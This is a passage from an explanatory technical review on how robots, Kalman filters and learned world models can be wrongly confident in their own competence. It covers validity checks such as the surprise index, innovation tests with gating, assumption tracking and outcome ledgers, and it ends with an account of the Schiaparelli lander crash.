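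*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a robot will succeed at a task under way. The method trains a small network to score how closely each moment resembles the same stage of successful demonstrations, then converts the score to a probability using runs with known outcomes. On one set of shifted simulated tasks, where a robot policy succeeded 67 per cent of the time, the estimates had a Brier score of 0.025 (lower is better). Stating 67 per cent every time would have scored about 0.22. However, the researchers refitted the conversion on outcomes from each shifted set, so the result shows that resemblance to past successes still separated good runs from bad ones, but not that a conversion fitted on one set of tasks would be accurate on another. Even after refitting, the estimator appeared to rate a few failures as near-certain successes when the lighting or the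 meaning of the instructions changed. On a real arm, the estimates for folding a towel scored 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from stating 50 per cent every time.

### Unmodelled dynamics

A model that omits a cause can go wrong even if it is never moved to a new setting. Suppose a Kalman filter tracks a target along a line using measurements that each have a variance of 1. The filter assumes the target is stationary, but the target drifts 0.1 units per step.

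If the filter starts with no prior information, its estimate after *n* steps is the average of all *n* measurements, which is the best possible estimate for a target that stands still. Its reported variance is 1/*n*, so after 100 steps its reported standard deviation is 0.1. But the target moves 0.1 units per step, and the average is centred on where it was halfway through the period. The estimate therefore lags by 0.1 × (100 − 1)/2 = 4.95 units on average, almost 50 times the reported standard deviation.

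| Steps | Reported standard deviation | Average lag | Lag in reported standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 4.95 | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 49.95 | about 1,580 |

More data make this worse in two ways. Every measurement lowers the reported variance, whatever value it has. The estimate also moves only 0.05 units per step, half as fast as the target, so the lag grows by 0.05 units every step. By step 100 the filter moves its estimate only a hundredth of the way to each new measurement, so a reading five units away, which ought to be alarming, shifts the estimate by 0.05.

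The usual fix is to add random motion to the model, which stops the filter from giving ever less weight to new measurements, but the engineer has to guess the size of an effect that the model leaves out. With the variance of that motion set at 0.1 per step, the lag settles at 0.27 units and the reported standard deviation at 0.52, which is about right. With the variance set at 0.01, the lag settles at 0.95 and the reported standard deviation at 0.31, so the filter is still overconfident by a factor of three.

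*Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) proposes a filter that needs no such guess. A standard filter follows Bayes' rule, which weighs each possible position by how well it explains the measurements. With enough data, almost all the weight goes to one position, even if no single position explains the measurements well. The new filter scores its whole spread of positions by how well they jointly predict the next measurement. It uses the logarithm of the average likelihood, where the standard method uses the average of the logarithm. A narrow spread scores well only if the measurements fall where it predicts, so the uncertainty collapses only if the model fits.

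In the simplest example, a target jumps to a new position after step 20. At step 21, the new filter barely changes its position estimate, since one odd reading could be a sensor fault, but it increases its uncertainty estimate. The reading at step 22 therefore gets more weight, and the position estimate catches up quickly. A standard filter's uncertainty estimate stays small, so its position estimate continues to lag.

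Shen and colleagues compared filters over 500 simulated runs with a moving target. Their own filter did best when the target manoeuvred unexpectedly, but a filter that discounts surprising measurements did better when the only fault was occasional wild sensor readings. In a simulated atmosphere whose driving forces changed without warning, however, two such discounting filters did worse than an ordinary one because they rejected one accurate reading after another as faulty. Shen and colleagues' filter runs 10 to 20 times slower than a standard Kalman filter, and its theoretical properties are not yet well understood. Its tests featured abrupt changes and erratic noise. It might take longer to detect a slow drift, since each early reading would be only slightly surprising.

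A filter can be overconfident even when its model isn't missing a cause. Jiang, Shi and Moura (2024) show in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* that when measurements depend nonlinearly on the state, as with radar distance, the usual approximations tend to make a filter underestimate its error even if the model is right. Better sensors can make this worse because the filter's estimated error shrinks faster than its real error, which in some cases even grows.

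### Learned world models that imagine success

An engineer can see from the filter's equations that velocity is missing, but a neural network that generates video doesn't list the causes it accounts for, so its omissions show up only in what it generates. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video world models for such omissions. Each model received a written instruction and a photograph of a robot arm in a real scene, then generated a video of the arm at work.

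The benchmark has 1,207 pairs of a photograph and an instruction. In 533, the task is ordinary. In another 345, it is possible but awkward, for example because an obstacle is in the way or the wording is ambiguous. Another 228 are counterfactual, meaning the instruction conflicts with the scene or with physics. It may refer to an object that isn't there, or require the arm to put something into a container too small for it. In the last 101, the task is harmful. Three people rated each of 1,260 videos on a scale from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

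| Video model | Task completion, ordinary | Task completion, counterfactual | Realism, ordinary | Realism, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling-v2.6 | 0.842 | 0.725 | 0.608 | 0.374 |
| Veo-3.1-Fast | 0.650 | 0.633 | 0.425 | 0.258 |
| Cosmos-2B | 0.750 | 0.483 | 0.408 | 0.303 |
| Cosmos-14B | 0.658 | 0.504 | 0.517 | 0.347 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.333 | 0.190 |
| LingBot-World | 0.600 | 0.396 | 0.567 | 0.426 |
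| Wan2.2 | 0.683 | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.386 |

These figures are average ratings, not shares of videos. A trustworthy model should score close to zero on task completion for a counterfactual instruction, since the task can't be done. Kling-v2.6, the best model on ordinary tasks, scored 0.725. Li and colleagues use the term "hallucinated execution" for videos that appear to show the task completed, but only because the model has invented a missing object, altered an existing one or shown a physically impossible interaction. In one example, the instruction mentions a white cup that is not in the photograph, and two models generated a cup and had the arm manipulate it.

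If a robot used such videos as rollouts, it would report a good chance of fetching a cup that doesn't exist. People gave the counterfactual videos much lower marks for realism, but an AI judge, GPT-5.4, was more lenient. It rated the full benchmark and gave Kling's counterfactual videos 0.782 for realism, while people gave a sample of them 0.374. This gap matters because engineers sometimes let an AI model decide whether a simulated run succeeded.

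The result does not transfer directly to every world model. These seven generate video from an instruction that describes the ending. The models that engineers use to score robot policies usually predict what follows from specific movements, which reveal less about the intended outcome. But in *DreamTrue*, comparison models of this second kind showed failed grasps as completed ones, so the bias towards success is not confined to models given instructions. *RoboTrustBench* also involved no robots, and its researchers have not yet tested whether its scores predict how real ones perform.

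### A wrong self-model

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a review, points out that a robot cannot observe its own body from the outside, the way it observes its surroundings. It has to infer its condition from sensors that are part of that body.

A damaged limb is the case that engineers have studied most. In 2006, engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape from two tilt sensors. It kept 15 candidate self-models, searched for the movement on which they disagreed most, performed it, and revised the candidates to fit the result. After 16 rounds, it used the best candidate to plan a way of walking. When the engineers removed the lower part of one leg, the same process produced a self-model with a shorter leg and then a new gait. They designed the process to restart after an unexpected sensor pattern or an outside signal. Disagreement among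 the candidates correlated only moderately with error (0.43 over 30 experiments), so the candidates could sometimes agree on a wrong body.

Later robots learned to detect damage with a camera. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; journal version 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson had a robot arm learn its shape from video of its own random movements. The self-model predicts what the camera should record for a given set of joint angles. When the researchers replaced one part of the arm with a bent one, the camera image no longer matched the prediction. The mismatch shrank as they retrained the model on new images.

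*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) describes a four-legged robot with a camera mounted on it. One network predicted how the robot would move after a command, and another estimated from the camera images how it had moved. When half of the last segment of a hind leg was missing, the robot veered to the right, and the two networks' outputs differed sharply. About 30 minutes of random movements gave the researchers enough data to retrain the self-model, and the robot could then walk forward again.

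In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025) identified damage to a six-legged robot using a single cheap motion sensor and no camera. Their program simulates the robot with various parts missing and searches for the version whose tilting and turning best match the sensor's recording. It identifies the damaged legs in under ten minutes, even from walks on sand or rocks.

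All these methods detect damage by comparing a prediction with a measurement, and a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) describes how noisy images distort the body shape that a robot learns, so a dirty lens could be mistaken for a bent arm. The measured movements used to retrain the four-legged robot's self-model also came from the second network, so an error in that network would have carried over into the repaired self-model. Chen and Tan warn that even a self-model that fits the images well can have the geometry of the joints wrong.

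Some robots recover from damage without using a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with methods that search directly for a way of moving that works. A robot that recovers this way may walk well, but if its competence reports still come from the old self-model, they describe the undamaged body.

A worn actuator (a motor or other part that produces movement) is harder to notice than a broken leg. If a task takes ten movements in a row and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If wear lowers each movement's success rate to 95 per cent, the task succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, but the software still reports 90 per cent and no single movement looks very different from before. Experiments have mostly dealt with sudden faults. *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking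 neural network*, for instance, describes a robot that raises an alarm when its sensed and predicted arm positions disagree. Its test of motor failure simulated an arm that stopped responding to commands altogether, which is much easier to notice than gradual wear.

A miscounted resource is an error in the machine's record of what it has left. Suppose an electric delivery truck starts with 100 units of charge, and its software subtracts one unit per kilometre. Because the battery is old, the truck really uses 1.1. After 80 kilometres, the software's count is 20 units, but the battery holds 12. The next stop is 15 kilometres away. In every rollout, the truck starts with 20 units and arrives with 5 to spare, so the software reports near-certain success. The real truck stops after about 11 kilometres. Unlike a bent arm, the wrong count causes no odd movement before the charge runs out, so only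 something other than the count, such as a voltage reading, could reveal the shortage sooner.

### When a wrong model lowers confidence

The same faults can make a machine underconfident. If a mechanic fixes the truck's steering and nobody updates the self-model, the rollouts still simulate the old, unreliable steering, and the truck's reported confidence is too low. A filter set to a measurement variance of 4 when the true variance is 1 reports twice the standard deviation it should, provided the rest of its model is right. A robot can also be overconfident and underconfident at the same time. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that robot policies were systematically overconfident about some components of a movement and underconfident about others.

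Underconfidence is usually the safer error, and Hekler and colleagues suggest it may be preferable in medicine. But a supervisor who cancels safe runs because of it loses deliveries, and one who learns that the reports are always too low may start approving runs regardless of the report, even when a low figure is right.

### A fact with no variable in the model

Many of the errors so far are in quantities that the model represents. The truck's software has numbers for its charge and its steering, and better data can correct both. Errors are hardest to correct when they involve a fact that the model has no way to represent.

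Rudner and Toner describe a program that reads handwritten postcodes. It gives each digit from 0 to 9 a confidence score, and the scores must add up to one. If someone has squashed a bug on the page, the program still has to divide that total among the ten digits. Adding a "none of the above" option is difficult because the program would have to learn it from examples, and developers have no set of examples that represents everything that isn't a digit.

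The six-legged robot has the same limitation. Its self-model marks each part of a leg as 1 if present and 0 if missing. Each leg has three parts, and losing one also removes any below it, so the model can represent 4,096 different bodies. None of them has a stiff joint or a bent shin, and Farghdani and colleagues explicitly exclude faulty sensors. If a joint seizes up, the search still returns whichever of the 4,096 bodies fits best. A large remaining mismatch would be a warning, but a leg that can't bend may move the body much as a shortened leg does, which would make the mismatch small.

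Learning doesn't solve this problem, because data can only favour descriptions that the model can express. Suppose the truck's software updates its steering probability after every run, and its model contains no ambushes. As the gang catches more trucks, the software counts the losses as steering failures and lowers that probability. The reported chance of success falls too, and may end up close to the real one, so the machine looks well calibrated to the supervisor. But the planner now chooses routes with fewer turnings, when it should be avoiding places where motorcycles can hide, and the mechanic who inspects the steering finds nothing wrong with it.

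## What model-validity checks measure

The supervisor in the earlier examples had to guess how likely the truck's model was to be valid. Engineers use validity checks to replace part of that guess with a measurement. Each check compares something the model predicts or assumes with a reference, such as a sensor reading, a log of past runs or the outcome of a task. The check misses any error that doesn't affect that comparison, even if the error greatly affects the machine's chance of success.

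### The surprise index

The surprise index compares an observation with everything the model considered possible at that moment. It is the total probability of all outcomes that the model rated less probable than the one that occurred:

SI(*e*) = sum of *p*(*x*) over all outcomes *x* with *p*(*x*) < *p*(*e*)

Here *e* is the observation and *p* is the model's predicted distribution. For a continuous quantity such as position, an integral replaces the sum. A value near 0 means that the observation was among the least likely under the model.

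Suppose a delivery robot's model predicts how many craters its sensors will detect at the next step. It gives a probability of 0.55 to none, 0.25 to one, 0.12 to two, 0.06 to three and 0.02 to four. If the sensors detect two craters, the less probable outcomes are three and four, so the index is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. If they detect three, only four is less probable, so the index is 0.02. If the alarm goes off when the index is below 0.05, detecting three craters sets it off but detecting two does not.

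Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, compare the index to a p-value, which measures how extreme an observation would be if a hypothesis were true. Like a p-value, the index for a continuous quantity falls below 0.05 on 5 per cent of readings even when the model is right. Conlon and colleagues calculate a separate index for each of several quantities and use the smallest, which raises this false-alarm rate to almost 10 per cent for two independent quantities. A single low value could come from a rare event that the model allows for or from an anomaly that the model explains badly. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) recommends the index because the two are generally hard to tell apart.

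The designer chooses which quantities to monitor, and errors in the others go undetected. A robot that monitors only craters gets no alarm when its battery drains too fast. The index also detects overconfident models, but not models that are too vague to plan with. Suppose the robot's model predicts that it will be at the 10-metre mark, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and it is really at 13 metres. The index is 0.003, but with a standard deviation of 10 metres it would be 0.76, and the same error would raise no alarm.

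### Reassessment after a surprise

Conlon and colleagues use the index to decide when a robot should recompute its competence report. Before the task, the software simulates the run, stores the predicted distribution for every time step and reports its confidence. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction. If the index falls below the threshold, it simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current state and issues a new report.

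They tested this on a simulated robot that delivered cargo to one of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust disturbed its sensors and movements. In one condition, the robot picked a destination at random. In another, it first assessed all three and chose the one with the highest confidence. In the third, it could also reassess and change its destination on the way, with a trigger of 0.05. The robot attempted 100 deliveries in each condition, once with fixed obstacles and once with obstacles that moved at the tenth time step without its knowledge. With fixed obstacles, reassessment made no difference. When the obstacles moved, the robot made significantly more deliveries if it could reassess than in either of the other conditions.

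The test conditions favoured the method. The robot ran its simulations on a copy of the simulated world with the same dynamics, and the copy's only fault was an out-of-date map of craters and dust. The method monitored the numbers of craters and dust zones within sensor range, which are the first quantities an out-of-date map gets wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how well the method would work with a worn wheel, or with craters that did more damage than the model assumed. In a further experiment, the researchers added and removed obstacles during the run, and the reported confidence fell and rose accordingly. They did not test whether the confidence figures matched the robot's actual success rates.

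A more basic limit is that the new report comes from the same model as the old one. Suppose a robot has 100 seconds to travel 100 metres. Its self-model assumes a speed of 2 metres per second, but a damaged wheel has cut the real speed to 0.8. The robot soon falls behind the predicted position, and the index triggers a reassessment. The new simulation starts from the correct position, but still at 2 metres per second:

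| Seconds elapsed | Metres covered | Arrival time in the new forecast | Real arrival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 62 s | 125 s |
| 40 | 32 | 74 s | 125 s |
| 60 | 48 | 86 s | 125 s |
| 80 | 64 | 98 s | 125 s |

Every report until about the 83rd second would forecast an on-time arrival. The alarms would be more informative than the reports, because each new forecast would soon prove wrong and set off another alarm. An operator who saw only the updated percentage would miss these repeated errors.

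Reassessment helps when something else corrects the model first. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes ten demonstrations in which an obstacle appeared in a real robot's path. The robot's camera detected the obstacle, and the software added a simulated one to the world model. The index triggered a reassessment because the robot had stopped while the model still predicted steady movement. The reassessment took the obstacle into account because the camera had supplied the correction. A forward-facing camera would not have supplied one for a damaged wheel.

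### Goodness of fit to past runs

Israelsen and colleagues propose measuring model validity as goodness of fit, meaning how probable it is that the model would have generated the states, actions and rewards logged on the machine's earlier runs. A poor fit to a long record is harder to dismiss as bad luck than a single surprising observation. The test doesn't depend on whether the truck followed a good plan, since a bad plan also produces evidence of how the roads and the steering behave.

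Suppose the truck's model gives it a probability of 0.7 of reaching the intersection it steers for, and the log covers 200 attempts. The model predicts 140 successes, and the log shows 118. A standard chi-square test sums the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

22²/140 + 22²/60 = 11.5

If the model were right, a value that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such logs, so an engineer should reject the model. With only 20 attempts and 12 successes, the success rate would be about the same, but the statistic would be an unremarkable 0.95, and the check would miss the error because the log was too short.

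Other errors pass the check even when the record is long. Suppose the truck steers correctly 90 per cent of the time on dry roads and 50 per cent on wet ones, and half the logged attempts were in the rain. The overall rate is 70 per cent, so a model that predicts 70 per cent for every day fits the log perfectly. An engineer would find the fault only by separating wet days from dry ones. The log also has no data on roads the truck never took, so a planner that avoids a back road because the model rates it as dangerous will never collect the evidence that could correct the rating.

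Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't be run before the first delivery in a new road network, because there are no logs yet. They suggest that engineers could instead use formal methods to prove mathematically that, in the model, the truck can reach or escape particular states with some minimum probability. That would show that the model is suitable for planning, but not that it describes the new town accurately. They also describe goodness of fit as an open problem for models without an explicit table of transition probabilities, such as simulators and neural networks.

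### Innovation tests

A Kalman filter allows a check at every step, because every measurement produces an innovation, the gap between the predicted and the actual reading. The normalized innovation squared (NIS) divides the square of that gap by the variance that the filter expected it to have:

NIS = (innovation)² / (*P* + *R*)

As before, *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the sensor noise. If the filter predicts an altitude of 100 metres, the altimeter reads 106, and *P* and *R* are both 9, the NIS is 6²/(9 + 9) = 2. When the model is right, the NIS averages 1. For *m* quantities measured together, the formula uses a matrix of variances and covariances, and the average is *m*.

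*Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) explains how to interpret departures from that average. The filter is overconfident if the observed average is too high, because its predictions miss by more than its estimated uncertainty implies, and underconfident if the average is too low. Over 50 independent measurements of two quantities, a correct model gives an average between about 1.48 and 2.59 in 95 per cent of cases.

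The test needs only sensor data, so a machine can run it during a mission, but it treats the sensor as the reference. If an altimeter always reads 5 metres too high and the filter has no other source of altitude, the filter's estimate will also settle 5 metres too high. Predicted and measured altitudes then agree, and the innovations show no sign of the error. Errors in *P* and *R* can also cancel, since the formula contains only their sum, so a filter that underestimates its own error and overestimates the sensor's can have innovations of the expected size. Chen and colleagues also require successive innovations to be uncorrelated, which reveals some of these cases.

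The consistency test described earlier is stronger because it uses the estimate's actual error instead of the innovation. It showed that the simulated drone tracker was overconfident, which the innovations had not revealed. But the test requires the true position, which engineers usually get from a detailed simulation of the system, according to Chen and colleagues. A simulation is itself a model and may have its own faults.

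### How gating changes the evidence

Many tracking filters discard any measurement whose NIS exceeds a threshold, a practice called gating. It protects the estimate from wild readings, such as a radar echo from the wrong object. For two measured quantities, a threshold of 5.99 keeps 95 per cent of measurements if the model is right.

Gating also removes the measurements that would count most heavily against the model. Barak Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, calculates how much this distorts the innovation test when the model is correct. With two measured quantities and a 95 per cent gate, the average NIS of the accepted measurements is 1.685 instead of 2, a ratio of 0.842, so the accepted data look more consistent with the model than they should. The ratio is 0.744 with a 90 per cent gate and 0.953 with a 99 per cent gate.

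The distortion grows if several measurements pass the gate and the filter keeps only the one closest to its prediction, as many trackers do. The average drops to about 0.91 with two candidates and to 0.19 with ten. Or's calculation treats all the candidates as equally good measurements, so the drop comes only from selecting the one closest to the prediction.

These low averages can cause errors in software that adjusts a filter automatically. When the average is below 2, the software treats the assumed sensor noise as too high and lowers it. This narrows the gate, so the filter discards more good measurements. In Or's simulations of 1,200 runs with 120 steps each, this process lowered the assumed noise variance to about 80 per cent of the true value. Dividing the NIS by 0.842 before the adjustment brought the result to 104 per cent. However, this correction relies on the model being right,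 because the factor is 0.842 only in that case.

Gating can discard most of the evidence that a model is wrong. Suppose a filter measures one quantity, and its innovations should centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but an error in the model makes them centre on 3. The gate accepts innovations between −2 and 2. Only 16 per cent fall in that range, so the filter discards 84 per cent of its measurements, and all those it keeps have passed the check.

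The error still shows in the accepted innovations, which nearly all lie on one side of zero and have an average NIS of about 2.4, whereas a correct model with this gate would give 0.77. The rejection rate is the clearest sign, because with a correct model the filter would discard fewer than 5 per cent of measurements. But software that tests readings one at a time and stores only the accepted ones doesn't record that rate. A larger error also leaves fewer accepted readings to examine, only about three in 100,000 if the innovations centred on 6.

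When a filter rejects many sensor readings in a row, the sensor may be broken or the filter's prediction may be wrong, and the designer has to decide in advance which explanation the software will act on. In 2023, the altitude filter on the Hakuto-R lunar lander acted on the wrong one and rejected readings from a working altimeter. A standard filter has some protection because its stated uncertainty grows while it accepts no measurements. This widens the gate, the range of readings the filter will accept, and may eventually let the readings back in. But if the designer assumed very little random motion, this can take longer than the mission allows.

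### Tracking a list of assumptions

All the checks so far test predictions, but engineers can also test the assumptions behind them. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues have designers list what each of a robot's programs assumes and write a small program to check each assumption. One of their simulated robots had to drive to a charger within a time limit. Its mapping program assumed, among other things, that camera images were up to date and that nothing else in the room was the same colour as the robot. Its route planner assumed that obstacles stayed put, and its controller assumed that the robot drove straight.

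A violated assumption may not matter, so the method estimates its effect from past runs. The planner first calculates how long the rest of the task should take if every assumption holds. The software then finds earlier runs with a similar pattern of violations and checks how much longer than planned they took. Suppose 50 seconds have passed, the planner expects 60 more, and the time limit is 150. If three similar runs took 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9 times as long as planned, the predicted totals are 122, 140 and 164 seconds. Two of the three are within the limit, so if the runs are weighted equally, the reported chance of success is 67 per cent.

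In each of four simulated mazes, with 41 runs per maze, the rate of detected violations correlated strongly with the time the robot took (0.78 to 0.89). The method also separated successes from failures early in the task, both for this robot and for a real arm that arranged coloured blocks. However, the researchers caused the maze violations by adding camera noise or distortion and by changing the robot's speed or steering, and they had written checks for all of these. The correlations therefore show that the method works for faults designers expect.

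Predictions stayed optimistic for too long when faults were less expected. When the researchers damaged a wheel more severely than in any earlier run, the robot detected the violations but kept predicting success for a long time, because it had no comparable runs to learn from. In a simulated maze, they added walls partway through. One check detected the new walls, but none covered the assumption that the robot would not hit a wall. The robot began colliding with walls frequently after step 29, but the prediction based on assumption checks did not respond until step 36. In a trial with the real arm, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The check for moving objects malfunctioned, and the same kind of prediction stayed optimistic for the full minute of interference.

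Cao and colleagues therefore add progress checks, which measure results such as average speed or the share of the task completed. These respond to any fault that slows the robot down, including faults nobody anticipated. In the block trial, predictions that included progress checks became pessimistic after 30 to 40 seconds. Progress checks react slowly because a good start outweighs recent trouble. They also miss faults that cause no delay until it is too late, such as the electric truck's miscounted battery, which would have left the truck on schedule until it stopped.

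The strongest objection to the method is that nobody can be sure the list of assumptions is complete. Cao and colleagues concede that it can be "difficult or even infeasible to identify all assumptions". They also left some known assumptions unchecked, including the calibration of the real arm's camera, because a fault there was hard to detect during operation. The method also takes considerable work, since the self-assessment needed more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the programs that drove the robot to its charger. A smaller set of checks, covering only the sensors, did nearly as well in those tests, but the faults included camera noise and distortion, which sensor checks are suited to detect.

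A later paper, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023), adds a second assessment that estimates whether the first one's prediction is correct. This could help an operator decide which reports to act on, if the second assessment is reliable.

### Predictions settled by outcomes

A machine can also keep a record of which predictions came true, as weather services have done for decades. *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robots that plan with learned world models. One of its test cases is a simulated quadrotor that flies through indoor corridors and relies on its world model to predict whether the space beyond its sensor range is clear.

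When the planner uses such a prediction, the software stores it with a fixed rule for judging it. Once the quadrotor's camera can see the predicted area, the software applies the rule and records whether the prediction was right. It files the result by operating condition, region and how far ahead the prediction reached. The software then uses the record for similar predictions and current signals of reliability to estimate the probability that the next one will be right. If that estimate is below a threshold, the quadrotor looks again or plans less far ahead.

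With the weakest of three world models, using the record reduced the number of failed predictions that the planner had relied on from 50.3 to 19.3 per 20 flights, a reduction of 62 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 43 to 81). The quadrotor reached its goal in 68 per cent of flights with or without the record, though with 60 flights in each group the true difference could be as large as 17 or 18 percentage points either way. The researchers detected no difference in collisions. The method clearly reduced reliance on bad predictions, but the experiment gives no evidence that it made the flights safer or more successful.

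When a robot refuses a prediction, it may never learn whether the prediction would have been right. Li and colleagues dealt with this in a simpler simulated navigation task by making the robot act on a random share of the predictions it would have refused. Under ordinary conditions, at the two stricter thresholds they tried, 31 to 34 per cent of these predictions failed, compared with 17 to 21 per cent of the accepted ones. The refusals were better than chance, although about two thirds of the refused predictions were correct. When extra obstacles made one kind of area much less predictable, the failure rate of refused predictions rose to between 50 and 77 per cent.

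A robot that is more cautious about its predictions can perform worse overall. In the same navigation task with extra obstacles, the robot with the full record relied on 53 per cent fewer failed predictions than one whose estimates ignored the record, but it reached its goal in 29 per cent of runs instead of 39. On a real Franka arm that pushed objects towards a target, the version with the record completed 18 of 21 tasks. A version that accepted every prediction completed 20, and one that refused some at random completed all 21. The version with the record was also the slowest, at 163 seconds per task compared with 117 and 105. Part of the problem was that the short probing movement the arm made after a refusal could at first stop before it touched the object. Once the researchers lengthened the movement, the arm completed all 11 remaining tasks. There were too few tasks to rank the three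 versions.

In one trial, a long record of success delayed the arm's refusal to act. The arm had made 53 correct predictions about pushing a cylinder when its predictions began to fail. It would refuse to push if its share of correct predictions fell below 0.816. After 11 failures in a row, the record stood at 53 out of 64, or 0.828, and the arm kept pushing. The twelfth failure brought it to 53 out of 65, or 0.815, and the arm refused the next push with one action left in the trial. By the same arithmetic, a record of 10 successes would have led to refusal after 3 failures, and a record of 500 only after 113, so the check would respond more slowly to a change in conditions the longer the arm had been successful.

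The arm's record also depends on how predictions are judged. In this trial, a prediction counted as correct if the cylinder ended up within 4 centimetres of the predicted spot, and the twelve failures missed by 5.5 to 6.3 centimetres. Under the 9-centimetre tolerance the researchers had used in an earlier set of trials, all twelve would have counted as correct, and the arm would have had a perfect record.

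Some errors go undetected because of how the software groups results. If pushes fail only on a wet table and the categories do not include wetness, the software combines wet and dry results into one moderately good score. When Li and colleagues replaced their categories with random ones, the scores separated good predictions from bad ones no better than a single overall average did. Finer categories would help only with enough data. After 60 quadrotor flights, only 6 or 7 of 39 categories had the 25 results the software required to use a category by itself.

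The camera used to check the predictions can also be wrong. The software discarded 108 of 1,062 results from the real arm because it could not distinguish prediction errors from measurement errors. Li and colleagues point out that detecting a change in the camera would require an independent reference. Even with a perfect camera, the record measures only whether individual predictions come true, not whether the robot will complete its task.

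### Monitors that depend on the model they test

Unlike most of these checks, the record of outcomes depends little on the model. The surprise index compares an observation with the spread the model predicted, and the innovation test divides by a variance the filter calculated. If the model's estimate of uncertainty is too high, both checks become more lenient. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues criticize advanced safety monitors in general for this dependence on the model. A monitor that predicts a collision several seconds ahead has to use models of how the vehicle moves and what its sensors detect, which are the models engineers wanted to validate.

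Their alternative starts from a mathematical proof. In their example, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline on the sea floor and avoids obstacles. Before the mission, engineers prove that it will do so safely if certain assumptions hold. For instance, the vehicle must respond to commands roughly as the model predicts, and its obstacle detector must not miss anything. During the mission, monitors estimate the probability that each relevant assumption still holds, and the software combines these estimates into an overall confidence.

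If the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety, and if one fails, the vehicle may still be safe by luck. The probability that all the assumptions hold is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe. With four assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to hold, the probability that all four hold is 81 per cent if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 80 to 95 per cent depending on how they are related.

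The lower bound is valid only if the engineers have identified every assumption that could fail, so the method has the same weakness as assumption tracking. Ruchkin and colleagues, whose paper sets out a plan and reports no test results, also note that many assumptions concern quantities the vehicle cannot observe directly, such as its true distance from an obstacle. The monitor has to infer them from the vehicle's own sensors. In murky water, a blurred sonar image that causes the detector to miss an obstacle may also be the only evidence the monitor has about whether the detector is working.

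## Three spacecraft that acted on wrong estimates of their own position

Three spacecraft accidents, in 2005, 2016 and 2023, happened in broadly the same way. The software had a wrong estimate of the craft's position or orientation, a safeguard failed to correct it, and the craft acted on the estimate until it crashed. None of the spacecraft gave its operators a competence report, but any such report would have started from its wrong estimate, just as the truck's rollouts start from its estimated position.

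### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars to prepare for a later rover mission. It arrived on 19 October 2016 and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, reconstructs the descent from data the lander transmitted on the way down.

The lander had one set of motion sensors and a four-beam radar. Its design had almost no backups, according to Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues (2022) in *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design*. The software calculated the lander's orientation by adding up the rotation that the sensors measured. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018) gives the sensors' limit as about 187.5 degrees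 per second. When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander briefly swung faster than the sensors could measure.

A sensor is saturated when the true value exceeds its range. The sensor unit set a flag to indicate saturation, and while the flag was on, the software calculated the orientation as if the lander were rotating steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The engineers expected the flag to stay on for 15 milliseconds, long enough to add about 3 degrees of false rotation. It stayed on for about a second, and the error in the estimated orientation reached about 165 degrees, which put the lander almost upside down in the software's calculations.

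The swinging soon died down, and the error did no harm for almost a minute, until the radar came on. The radar measured distance along its beam, and the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the beam's estimated angle from the vertical to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres, which is below the ground.

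A consistency check compared the radar's measurements with the motion sensors' estimates of changes in speed and altitude. The two sources conflicted, and the check correctly failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only a radar fault as the explanation for a conflict, and they had reasoned that the lander could not land without its radar. So when the time limit ran out, the software used the radar readings anyway and combined them with the wrong orientation, which nothing on board tested. Tolker-Nielsen said the designers had instructed the software "to mix inconsistent information".

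| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute, and the rotation sensor saturates about a second later |
| 14:46:19 | The radar comes on |
| 14:46:46 | The software uses the radar readings despite the failed check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its back shell and parachute |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop at an altitude of about 3.7 km |
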